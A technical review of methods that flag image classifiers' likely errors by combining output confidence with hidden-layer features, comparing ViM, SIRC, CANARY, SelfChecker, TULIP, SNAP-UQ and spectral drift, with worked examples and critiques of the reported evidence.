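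However, that result concerns groups of inputs. A score that measured only the angle of rotation would also rise as accuracy fell, but it would give every digit at a given angle the same value, so it could not identify which ones the network misread. The evidence on individual answers is weaker, though the scores are mostly better than chance. For example, surprise had an AUROC of 0.70 on street-scene pixels. Softmax entropy scored 0.94 on the same pixels, so surprise would be a poor replacement for it. Surprise could still be a useful addition if it catches some of the errors that the output probabilities miss.

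## What hidden features add to the output probability

A hidden-feature score adds information to output confidence only if it helps separate right answers from wrong ones among answers with the same confidence. Suppose a classifier reports a confidence of 0.9 on 100 images and gets 90 of them right: 48 of the 50 images with the most typical features and 42 of the other 50. Output confidence ranks all 100 equally, but ranking them by typicality would put 8 of the 10 errors in the bottom half. If the classifier had got 45 right in each half, typicality would add nothing here, even if it ranked all the classifier's answers well on its own.

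Fusion combines the output probability and the hidden-feature score into a single score. Whether this helps depends on what the hidden-feature score measures and on the rule used to combine the two.

### Early combined scores

The first combined scores were meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, point out that some information in the features never reaches the logits. For example, if a network has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, there are at least 1,048 directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. ViM removes the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the length of what is left, the residual r(x). It then uses this length, multiplied by a constant α, as the logit of an imaginary "unfamiliar" class. The constant makes the new logit as large, on average, as the largest real one. The score is the softmax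 probability of the extra class:

ViM(x) = exp(α‖r(x)‖) / (exp(α‖r(x)‖) + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

ViM's score rises when the residual is longer or the logits are smaller. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists ViM among the methods that need training images but not their labels. On one ImageNet network, ViM separated ordinary images from four collections of unfamiliar ones with an average AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.866 for the next-best method.

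ViM is much worse than output confidence at finding errors on familiar images. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tested both on a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. ViM's AUROC for errors was 0.806, compared with 0.904 for output confidence. Most of the loss came from replacing output confidence with the sum over logits, which reached 0.821 by itself. The length of the residual scored 0.476, slightly worse than guessing.

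Xia and Bouganis therefore designed a rule, SIRC, that mostly keeps the ranking by output confidence unless the features are very unusual:

C = −(1 − s)(1 + exp(−b(t − a)))

Here s is output confidence and t is a hidden-feature score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs, such as the negative of the residual's length. They set a to three standard deviations below the average t on familiar images, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. For an image with average t, the last factor is 1.05 and has almost no effect. For an image five standard deviations below average, it is 8.4, so an answer with a confidence of 0.9 ranks about as low as an answer with a confidence of 0.2 on an average image.

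With the residual as t, SIRC raised the average AUROC from 0.910 to 0.926 for separating correctly classified images from images of unknown classes. The AUROC for detecting errors on known classes fell by less than 0.002. The hidden features therefore helped reject images of unknown classes but did not help find errors on known ones.

### What output confidence leaves out

Shin and Kim argue that a different residual score can also help predict errors, and they built a detector called CANARY to use it. They start from the fact that output confidence is a single number, so at any point in feature space it changes fastest in one direction, its gradient. A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves confidence unchanged to first order. On ViT-B/16, confidence is therefore locally insensitive to 767 of the 768 directions.

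This is also true of any single-number score, including CANARY's. Even a perfect detector, which reports the true chance that each answer is right, would have a single gradient and be locally insensitive to the other 767 directions. The argument therefore shows only that extra information could exist. Shin and Kim accept this and call it a necessary condition that experiments have to follow up.

There would be nothing extra to find if the softmax values were the true class probabilities, because output confidence would then already be the best possible score. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, show that only the largest probability has to be accurate. Let c(x) be the true chance that the answer to input x is right. By Bayes' rule,

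p(x | right) / p(x | wrong) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] · [P(wrong) / P(right)]

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking by the ratio on the left accepts the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers rejected. The ratio rises with c(x), so ranking by output confidence works equally well if the confidence equals c(x) for every input. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this. In the example of the 100 images, a confidence of 0.9 matches the overall accuracy, but the chance of a right answer is 0.96 for one half of the images and 0.84 for the other.

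Shin and Kim ran a factorial experiment, which tests combinations of several design choices. They varied which directions they removed from the features, how they measured distance, and whether they compared an input with all training images or only with those of its predicted class. With ViT-B/16 on ordinary validation images, comparing an input only with training images of its predicted class raised the AUROC of the score alone by 5.6 points, where a point is 0.01. The choice of distance measure changed it by 1.5 points and the choice of directions by 2.1. Combining the score with output confidence shrank the 5.6-point gain to about 0.2, and the gain was similarly small on every base model.

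Shin and Kim explain that a hidden-feature score can add little to the output probability when both respond to the same ambiguity, which they call conditional redundancy. For example, if an image's features lie between the ape and bear classes, they are far from those of a typical ape, but the softmax also divides its probability between the two classes. A hidden-feature score's own AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add.

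The comparison with the predicted class still improved the fused score for every base model on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Comparing with all training images helped less, and made the fused score worse on ViT-B/16.

Some of this benefit may come from identifying difficult classes rather than unusual images. Shin and Kim found that classes with more widely spread residuals also had higher error rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64. A table of error rates for each predicted class might capture part of the same signal, but they did not include one in their comparison.

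Their claim that a detector avoids redundancy only by removing the directions of greatest variation is too strong. The fused AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 as they increased the share of directions removed from none to 90%. The residual therefore contains enough of the extra information, but isolating it is optional. The main practical benefit of isolating it is that CANARY stores fewer numbers for each training image.

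### How CANARY works

CANARY has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the frozen base model and keep the features of those it classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most (the top principal components) and remove them from every feature vector. With ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the stored images of its predicted class.
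4. Convert the distance to a percentile s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert output confidence to a percentile s_m in the same way, so that a high value of either suggests a right answer.
5. Combine the percentiles:

S = w ln(s_m) + (1 − w) ln(s_r)

Suppose w is 0.8. One image has a confidence percentile of 0.9 but very unusual features, with s_r = 0.02. Its score is 0.8 ln(0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.02) = −0.87. Another image has a confidence percentile of 0.6 and s_r = 0.7. It scores −0.48, so the more confident answer ranks lower. With w = 0.95, the value chosen for ViT-B/16, the scores would be −0.30 and −0.50, and the first image would rank higher.

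The logarithm gives extreme values more influence. At w = 0.8, a fall in s_r from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.07, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers it by 0.46. If an image is farther from its class than every validation image, s_r is zero and the logarithm is undefined, so an implementation needs a small minimum value for s_r.

Shin and Kim chose nearest neighbours because no Gaussian model suited every network. On ViT-B/16, a Gaussian with a separate covariance for each class had about the same AUROC before fusion as nearest neighbours (0.748 and 0.747). On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network whose residuals include more extreme values, the Gaussian scored 0.746 and nearest neighbours scored 0.771.

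The rule for combining scores also matters. In one test, Shin and Kim combined output confidence with the error left after reconstructing an image's features from a compressed version. Output confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.854 on ViT-B/16. An existing rule, which multiplies output confidence by one minus the percentile of the error, lowered this to 0.752. CANARY's rule gave 0.849 with the same two signals.

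*ShiftGuard* also found that fusion can hurt, in a small study of one network on CIFAR-10. It combined output confidence, entropy and the distance to the centre of the predicted class using logistic regression fitted on 1,000 labelled images, 76 of which the network had misclassified. Adding the distance lowered AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. One proposed explanation is that the most confident answers have nearly equal output confidence, so noise in the distance can easily reorder them. CANARY's percentiles spread these answers out, which should reduce this problem. Setting w to 1 also recovers the ranking by output confidence, so the rule can ignore an unhelpful distance.

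### Results on shifted images

Shin and Kim tested five base models on 77 shifted image sets each, for a total of 385 tests. Of the 77 sets, 75 come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, drawings and other renditions. CANARY matched or improved on output confidence in 382 tests by e-AURC and 379 by AUROC, and its largest loss of AUROC was 0.0002. The tests are far from independent, since 375 of them use altered copies of the same validation photographs.

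The table shows the gains in AUROC points. ObjectNet, which was not among the 77 sets, contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Base model | AUROC of output confidence, ordinary images | w | Mean gain, 77 shifted sets | Gain, ImageNet-A | Gain, ImageNet-R | Gain, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
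| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

CANARY helped most where output confidence was weakest. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law and suggest using it with ordinary validation images to forecast the gain before any shift occurs. They also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning. In the first, output confidence had an AUROC of 0.865 on ordinary images, and the average gain on shifted images was 0.42 points. In the second, the AUROC was 0.878 and the average gain was 0.08 points. On ObjectNet, the first version gained 1.04 points and the second almost nothing.

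Shin and Kim conclude that the quality of output confidence causes the gain. The comparison rules out a difference in architecture as the cause. But fine-tuning changes both the hidden features and the outputs, so comparing two models cannot show which change was responsible.

On CIFAR-100, CANARY matched or beat output confidence in 136 of 150 tests, and its largest loss was 0.0004. It also improved on output confidence in all 77 tests on DINOv2, a model that learned its features without class labels. SIRC was less reliable on the five main models. Its residual version matched or improved e-AURC in 289 of 385 tests, and its largest AUROC loss was 0.039.

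Other methods sometimes did much better than CANARY on a particular kind of image. fDBD scores an image by how far its features lie from the boundaries between classes, which is close to the information that Shin and Kim consider redundant. Yet on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and drawings, fDBD alone had a higher AUROC than CANARY for all five models (0.856 compared with 0.829 on ViT-B/16, for example). Information about class boundaries may therefore be less redundant on such images than on ordinary photographs. Overall, fDBD was a riskier choice, with an average AUROC of 0.815 for ViT-B/16 on shifted images, compared with 0.854 for output confidence.

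CANARY cannot correct an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. For example, if a bear in an unusual pose produces the features of an ordinary ape, neither output confidence nor the residual indicates the error.

### Gains from the logits alone

Weak output confidence may come from how the softmax turns logits into one number, and it may be fixable without hidden features. Cattelan and Silva divide the logits by their p-norm, a measure of their overall size, and use the largest result as the confidence score. This fixed the classifiers whose confidence had ranked their answers unusually badly. Afterwards, a classifier's selective classification performance depended almost entirely on its accuracy.

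A simpler alternative is the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one class a logit of 10, another 5, and the remaining 998 a logit of 4 each. The small probabilities of the 998 classes add up, so output confidence is only 0.29 even though the second-largest logit is far below the largest. If the two largest logits are instead 10 and 9.5 and the rest are 0, output confidence is 0.61. The second prediction has the higher output confidence, although its margin is only 0.5, compared with 5 for the first.

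Heng and Soh tested the margin with and without a feature distance, which compares how close an input lies to training images the model got right and to those it got wrong. They used AURC, normalised so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The figures below are averages over ImageNet and three shifted collections for EVA, a highly accurate image classifier, and for a version of CLIP, which matches images to text.

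| Score | EVA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.264 | 0.479 |
| Logit margin | 0.172 | 0.239 |
| Feature distance | 0.180 | 0.263 |
| Logit margin and feature distance | 0.157 | 0.193 |

For EVA, the margin alone achieved 86% of the total improvement. The feature distance alone did almost as well, but adding it to the margin helped only slightly, so the two scores must share much of their information. Heng and Soh justify adding scores with a proof that assumes the evidence from each can be multiplied. This would count shared evidence twice, although the fused score still did best in their tests. On product reviews classified by a small language model, adding the feature distance to output confidence lowered the normalised AURC from 0.368 to 0.354, while the margin alone did slightly worse than output confidence.

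The full set of output probabilities also contains information that its maximum leaves out. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, learn a weight d for each pair of classes from hundreds to a few thousand right and wrong answers:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

If errors are common when a network splits its probability between cat and dog but rare when it splits it between cat and truck, the method gives the first pair a larger weight. Two answers with the same output confidence of 0.8 can then get different scores. At a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers, the method accepted the fewest wrong ones in 11 of 20 experiments, but its AUROC was similar to that of the other methods.

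Shin and Kim's comparison includes neither the margin nor normalised logits. Some of CANARY's gain on models with weak output confidence may therefore come from information already in the logits. Testing this would require fusing the residual with a repaired logit score and measuring how much of the gain remains.

### Practical value and labels

For ViT-B/16, a gain of 0.08 points means CANARY correctly orders 8 more of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. AUGRC is easier to relate to practical use because it measures accepted errors per input, averaged over all coverage levels. On Shin and Kim's shifted images, it fell from 98.2 to 98.0 accepted errors per 1,000 images for ViT-B/16 and from 155.3 to 153.3 for EfficientNet-B4.

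The benefit could be greater among the most confident answers, whose errors Shin and Kim most want to catch. The e-AURC gives these errors the most weight, and it fell by 11% for EfficientNet-B4 but by less than 1% for ViT-B/16. Error counts at fixed coverage would show the effect more directly, but Shin and Kim report only measures that cover the whole ranking.

*ShiftGuard* reports a harmful fusion in which adding the distance raised the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers from 8 to 34, and among the 9,000 most trusted from 282 to 286. The study also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 250 labelled images to set the threshold, the score without distance could accept 71% of the test images, while the fused score could not meet the target at any threshold. With 1,000 labelled images, the score without distance could accept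 85% and the fused score 81%.

CANARY needs little time and memory, so even a small gain may be worth having. It adds about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, and its stored features take up about 0.6 gigabytes for ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim describe it as training-free because it does not train a network, but it still needs labels for ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images, about 7,750 of which ViT-B/16 gets wrong.

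Heng and Soh measured how their fused score changes with fewer labels. For CLIP on ImageNet, the margin alone had a normalised AURC of 0.246. Adding nearest-neighbour distances lowered it to 0.187 with all the training labels, 0.200 with 10% of them and 0.229 with 1%. With 0.1%, or about one image per class, it was 0.245, almost no improvement over the margin alone.

Checking whether fusion helps also takes labels. When *ShiftGuard* compared output confidence with and without entropy on 10,000 labelled test images, the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC ran from −0.0004 to +0.0015. CANARY's average gain of 0.0008 on ViT-B/16 would fall within that range.

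## Agreement and change from layer to layer

Most of the scores described so far use hidden features from a single layer, but other detectors compare layers. If the features in a classifier's middle layers resemble those of ape images but its answer is "bear", the later layers have changed the classification, and the answer may be wrong. Some detectors check which class the features at each layer indicate. Others check whether the features change between layers as they do for training images.

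### Right answers that later layers overturn

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) measured how often an image classifier reaches the right class internally and then changes it. They attached six small internal classifiers at different depths. Each pools neighbouring positions to shrink a layer's features, then applies a single layer of weights to produce class probabilities. In their main example, they froze the original network and trained only the internal classifiers, using the network's own training images and labels.

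That example was VGG-16, a convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network classified 59% of the test images correctly. For another 16%, its final answer was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. These cases make up 39% of its errors. The highest share among the networks and datasets tested was about half.

The 16% figure is an upper limit on what anyone could recover, because it assumes we know which internal classifier to trust. Some of it also comes from having six extra chances to be right. The right answers that later layers changed had an average confidence of only about 0.3 at the internal classifier, compared with 0.6 for other right answers, so many were tentative guesses.

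Layers also often disagree when the final answer is right. The first internal classifier was right on 24% of the test images, including 3% that the full network got wrong, so both were right on 21%. The full network was right on 59%, so the first internal classifier disagreed with nearly two thirds of the network's right answers. Flagging every disagreement would raise too many false alarms to be useful, so a detector has to account for how much the layers disagree or which layers do.

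Kaya and colleagues measure the amount. Their confusion score adds up the distances between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier:

confusion = Σᵢ Σₖ |pₖ − pₖ⁽ⁱ⁾|

Here p is the final output and p⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of internal classifier i. If the final probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2 and an internal classifier gives 0.3 and 0.7, that classifier adds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the score. A classifier whose probabilities match the final ones adds nothing, and one classifier can add at most 2.

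On VGG-16, the confusion score was more than one standard deviation higher for wrong answers than for right ones, while the gap in output confidence was less than one standard deviation. Only 5.5% of the errors had less confusion than the average right answer, but 24% had more confidence than the average right answer. This comparison favours the confusion score, but the two cut-offs may wrongly flag different shares of right answers. Confidence scores bunch up near 1, so more than half of the right answers may lie above their own average. Comparing the AUROC of each score would have avoided this problem.

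The strongest evidence that a network's earlier layers can give the right answer when its final output is wrong comes from deliberate attacks. Kaya and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, which makes it label any image "dog" if a small white square appears in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38%, and the final output 12%. Stopping at the first classifier with a confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy on these images to 84%. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes the same gradual drift from the right class to the wrong one in adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. It proposes taking a vote among selected middle layers, excluding the last few.

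Ordinary errors are less clear-cut. Kaya and colleagues found 46 images that only the first internal classifier labelled correctly. One shows a banana. A map of the influential pixels suggests that the first classifier relied on the banana's overall shape, while the final layer relied on its exposed top and predicted "ice cream". The researchers suggest that later layers pick up fine details that are sometimes irrelevant.

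In language models, too, a late change can correct an answer as well as spoil it. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) examines models that take both images and text, using questions in which the two conflict. In many wrong answers, the prediction followed the image in the middle layers and the text in later layers. Abrupt changes also occurred in right answers, but in 89% of right answers to these questions, the prediction moved towards the image or held steady. The direction of change is useful here because the right answers depended on the image, but a general-purpose detector has no such information about which direction is correct.

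### SelfChecker's vote

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, turned the finding by Kaya and colleagues into an alarm called SelfChecker. It addresses the question of which layers to trust by learning a different set of layers for each class:

1. Run the training images through the frozen network. For each layer and each class, fit a kernel density to the features.
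2. For a new image, find the class with the highest density at each layer. This is the layer's inferred class.
3. Take the labelled validation images that the network called "bear". Try every possible combination of layers, and keep the one whose vote best identifies the wrong "bear" answers. Do the same for every other class.
4. When the network calls a new image "bear", let the layers chosen for "bear" vote. Raise a provisional alarm if at least half of them infer another class.
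5. Use further sets of layers, also chosen on the validation images, to propose a class. Cancel the alarm if the proposal matches the network's answer. If there was no alarm but the proposal differs from the answer, raise one.

Suppose the network classifies a photograph as "bear", and step 3 selected five layers for that class. The table shows made-up densities for the photograph's features.

| Layer | Density under "ape" | Density under "bear" | Inferred class |
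|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | ape |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.06 | ape |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | bear |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.08 | ape |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.40 | bear |

Three of the five layers disagree with the network, so SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm. If step 3 had chosen only layers 3 to 5, two of the three would have agreed with "bear", so there would be no alarm. Layers 2 to 5 would have split evenly. In the paper's text, SelfChecker raises an alarm only when fewer than half of the chosen layers agree with the network, but in the pseudocode a tie also raises an alarm.

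The vote discards how strongly each layer favours a class. Layer 4 barely favours "ape", and layer 5 favours "bear" by 40 to 1, yet each has one vote. Multiplying the densities across layers would favour "bear" by about 9 to 1, although this wrongly treats the layers as independent. Like the trust score, the vote doesn't account for how unfamiliar the image is overall.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on ten combinations of network and dataset, using images of handwritten digits and clothing, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On average, it caught 60.56% of the errors and raised false alarms on 2.04% of the right answers. The share of errors caught ranged from 42% for a small network on clothing to 84% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. VGG-16 made about 783 errors on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the method's rates there work out to about 386 errors caught and 107 false alarms.

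Much of the low false-alarm rate comes from step 5. With a 20-layer network on clothing, the vote alone caught 402 of 726 errors and raised 323 false alarms. Adding step 5 reduced the false alarms to 91 and the errors caught to 376. The choice of layers also matters. In a test of the vote alone with VGG-16 on clothing, the chosen layers caught 317 of 625 errors with 329 false alarms, while the same number of randomly selected layers caught 280 with 482 false alarms. Using every layer caught fewer errors than the chosen layers did, 209, but also raised fewer false alarms, 230.

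SelfChecker did better than ConfidNet, the detector by Corbière and colleagues, which caught 54% of the errors and raised false alarms on about 4% of right answers. Dissector, which trains small models on the internal layers, caught about as many errors as SelfChecker but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare these detectors with a tuned threshold on output confidence. They argue that output confidence is unreliable because 75% of VGG-16's errors on CIFAR-10 had a confidence above 0.7, but a threshold could still separate the errors if most right answers had a confidence above, say, 0.95. Their results support using several layers but don't show how much the layers add to output confidence.

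The method also needs many labels. Every experiment on the four image datasets used 10,000 labelled validation images. With 16 layers, step 3 compares 65,535 combinations of layers for each class. On CIFAR-100, it has about 100 validation images per class for this comparison, and VGG-16 gets about 33 of them wrong, so some combinations will look good by chance. The results come from separate test images, so they already reflect any harm this does. The effect of having few labels per class is clearer when SelfChecker replaces the network's answer with its own proposal. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on the datasets with ten classes but lowered it by 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues found that the proposals helped only with more than 200 validation images per class.

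SelfChecker was also adapted to two networks that steer a car. Steering has no classes for the layers to vote on, so this version raises an alarm when density at the hidden layers is low. It caught 99% of abnormal steering predictions for one network and 93% for the other. Because such predictions were rare, about two thirds of the alarms for the first network and three quarters for the second were false.

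### TULIP's weighted sum

SelfChecker uses labels to decide which layers count. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, avoid this by using disagreement between layers as a substitute label. Their method, TULIP, attaches internal classifiers like those of Kaya and colleagues and normally trains them together with the main network. Each one ends in an approximate Gaussian process, the kind of output layer used in SNGP. From its logits g, TULIP computes an uncertainty score for K classes:

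u = K / (K + Σₖ exp(gₖ))

With ten classes and every logit at 0, u is 0.5. If one logit rises to 5, u falls to 0.06. A combining head then takes a weighted average of these scores over all the internal classifiers.

To fit the weights, Benkert and colleagues hold out 10% of the training images and discard their labels. For each image, they count how often the predicted class switches from one internal classifier to the next, so the sequence ape, bear, bear, ape has two switches. Images with enough switches count as uncertain, and one switch is enough on the smaller datasets. The printed formula instead marks images with too few switches as uncertain, which is probably a misprint. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict which images are uncertain. The head thus learns to predict disagreement between layers, which may not match the network's errors.

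Most of the tests concern out-of-distribution detection. The table gives AUROCs for separating CIFAR-10 test images from images in three other collections, using a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.715 | 0.903 | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.725 | 0.914 | 0.943 |
| SNGP | 0.721 | 0.928 | 0.976 |
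| TULIP with equal weights | 0.716 | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| TULIP without Gaussian processes | 0.722 | 0.885 | 0.811 |
| TULIP | 0.738 | 0.936 | 0.946 |

TULIP beat the ordinary network on all three collections. With equal weights, or without the Gaussian processes, it did worse than the ordinary network on two of the three, so extra layers alone don't explain the gain. On ImageNet, Benkert and colleagues also attached internal classifiers to a network they had already trained, without changing the network itself. The AUROC for detecting corrupted images rose from 0.867 to 0.885.

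TULIP trains on only 90% of the labels, because its combining head uses the remaining images without labels. Benkert and colleagues also tested it with less data, removing 80% of the training images from half of the CIFAR-100 classes. They then measured how well each score picked out images of house numbers. TULIP had an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.747 for an ordinary network and 0.783 for SNGP. With a 101-layer network, its lead was smaller, at 0.807 against 0.793 for the best alternative. TULIP still had about 27,000 labelled images in these tests, so they show that it tolerates an uneven training set, not that it works with a handful of labels.

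In one experiment that did test for errors, Benkert and colleagues trained networks to recognise organs in CT scans taken along one plane of the body, then tested them on scans from that plane and another. Across six pairs of planes, TULIP's AUROC for detecting misclassifications was 0.7 to 2.4 points higher than the ordinary network's. With a different architecture, it was higher in only four of the six. TULIP's networks were trained differently from the ordinary ones and made different errors, so part of the gap in AUROC may come from the base model.

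### Can one set of weights preserve distance?

Benkert and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to combine layers. Feature collapse can hide the difference between two inputs at a late layer, even if an earlier layer kept them apart. Their proposition concerns a network whose first layer never gives two different inputs the same features. It states that weights r exist for which the distances at all layers add up to the distance between the inputs:

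Σₗ rₗ dₗ(x, x′) = C · d(x, x′), with C = 1 for suitable weights

The proof in the appendix defines a distortion ratio for each layer, ρₗ(x, x′), as the distance between the two inputs after the layer divided by the distance before it. Multiplying these ratios gives the distance at any depth, so

C = Σₗ rₗ · ρ₀(x, x′) · ρ₁(x, x′) · … · ρₗ(x, x′)

For a single pair of inputs, we can choose weights that make C equal 1. For example, if the first layer doubles the distance between the inputs, C equals 1 when that layer's weight is ½ and all the other weights are 0. But the ratios depend on the pair, so C does too. The proof doesn't show that one set of weights works for every pair, and in general no set does.

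For example, take the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and let the first layer square them to give 0, 1 and 4. The three values remain distinct, as the proposition requires. Let the second layer map them all to the same value, so that every distance there is 0 and only the first weight matters. The inputs 0 and 1 are 1 apart both before and after the first layer, so the weight must be 1. The inputs 1 and 2 also start 1 apart but end up 3 apart, so the weight would have to be ⅓, and no single weight fits both pairs. The mismatch is far greater in a real network, where 50,000 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs but each layer has only one weight.

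A weaker guarantee holds if the first layer maps different inputs to different features, its weight is positive and no other weight is negative. The weighted sum of distances is then above zero for any two different inputs, although it may be almost zero. This guarantee doesn't carry over to TULIP's score, which adds up one uncertainty value per layer, not distances between pairs. Two inputs with quite different features can have the same uncertainty at every layer, so the case for TULIP rests on its experiments.

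### Predicting the next layer

Comparing classes requires a classifier or a set of densities at each layer. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) compare the features directly in *SNAP-UQ*, which they designed for microcontrollers. These small chips have perhaps a few hundred kilobytes of memory, often too little for an ensemble.

SNAP-UQ usually examines two layers, one in the middle of the network and one near the end. For each, it compresses the features of the layer before and passes them to a small linear predictor. The predictor outputs an expected value μ and a standard deviation σ for every feature of the next layer. The surprise compares these with the actual features a:

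surprise = (1/n) Σᵢ ((aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Suppose a layer has two features, with predictions of 3.0 ± 0.5 and 1.0 ± 0.2. If the actual values are 3.5 and 1.6, the features are one and three standard deviations from their predictions, and the surprise is the mean of the squares, (1 + 9)/2 = 5. On familiar inputs, it should average about 1 if the predicted standard deviations match the size of the actual errors. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the units irrelevant, because doubling a feature doubles both its prediction and its standard deviation.

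If the next layer's features are a linear function of the previous layer's, plus Gaussian noise, the surprise is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the features to their predicted value, divided by n. Lee and colleagues' score measures the distance to a class mean instead, so the two scores can differ greatly. Suppose a feature normally doubles from one layer to the next and averages 2 in the later layer for apes. An image with a value of 5 in the earlier layer and 10 in the later one is far from the ape average, but its surprise is zero because the feature doubled as usual.

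The Gaussian model hides the fact that a trained layer normally computes its features from the previous layer with no randomness. A perfect predictor would therefore measure no surprise for any input, and surprise arises only because the predictor is too simple to reproduce the layer exactly. In this it resembles Lee and Har's imitation error, which also tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs. A more accurate predictor isn't necessarily a better detector, which may be one reason Lamaakal and colleagues list sensitivity to the size of the compressed features as a limitation.

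The predictors were trained without correctness labels, but the logistic function that turns the surprise into a final score was fitted on a small labelled set that includes corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. This function also takes in output confidence and the gap between the two largest class probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones on a mix of ordinary and corrupted inputs. The speech dataset contains short spoken commands.

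| Score | Handwritten digits | Speech | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| SNAP-UQ | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

SNAP-UQ improved on the softmax baseline by 15 points on digits, 4 on speech and 3 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it tied with averaging many runs of the network with random parts switched off. These figures are for a fused score, so they don't show how well the surprise alone would rank answers. Some of the gain could also come from the labelled set, or from training the predictors, which by default adjusts the base model too.

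The surprise may be more useful for detecting when a whole stream of inputs has gone wrong. When Lamaakal and colleagues fed a network increasingly corrupted digits, SNAP-UQ typically detected the drop in accuracy after 24 images, compared with 42 for the softmax baseline and 35 for the ensemble. On the smaller of their two microcontrollers, the CIFAR-10 version of SNAP-UQ needed 158 kilobytes of storage, and neither ensemble method fitted.

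### Spectral drift

Arunan J (2026) proposes another measure of abnormal change, called spectral drift, in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*. The method treats the features at each layer as a signal, like a sound recording, and uses a Fourier transform to measure how much of the signal lies at each frequency. Spectral drift is the distance between the frequency patterns of two successive layers. Arunan J hypothesizes that drift is larger when the network makes an error.

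For a 50-layer network tested on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, average drift was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, a difference of 1.9%. With so many images, this is statistically significant, but it is small compared with the spread within each group, which is about 1. The reported standardised difference is 0.16. If drift followed a bell curve in both groups with that separation, it would predict errors with an AUROC of about 0.55 on its own.

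The full detector adds other summaries of the features at five layers and feeds them to a small recurrent network trained on correctness labels. Its AUROCs were 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962 over three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The average is 0.79, but one run was at chance, and with only three runs a 95% interval for the average would include 0.5. Removing the Fourier features raised the first run's AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, so that run's success doesn't depend on spectral drift. On an 18-layer network, the detector's AUROC was 0.519. The study draws both its training errors and its evaluation errors from the validation set and doesn't describe a split between them, so the two high scores may come partly from testing the detector on images used to train it.

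The comparison with other methods is also doubtful. In this study, the AUROC was 0.505 for output confidence, 0.502 for an ensemble and 0.327 for Mahalanobis distance. The study attributes such low values to the difficulty of finding errors among ordinary images. Yet on the same dataset, output confidence reached 0.91 in tests by Zhu and colleagues and about 0.95 in tests by Jaeger and colleagues. The softmax baseline of Lamaakal and colleagues reached 0.84 on a very small network in a test that included corrupted images. Even on corrupted images from CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, Shin and Kim found an average of 0.79 for an 18-layer network.

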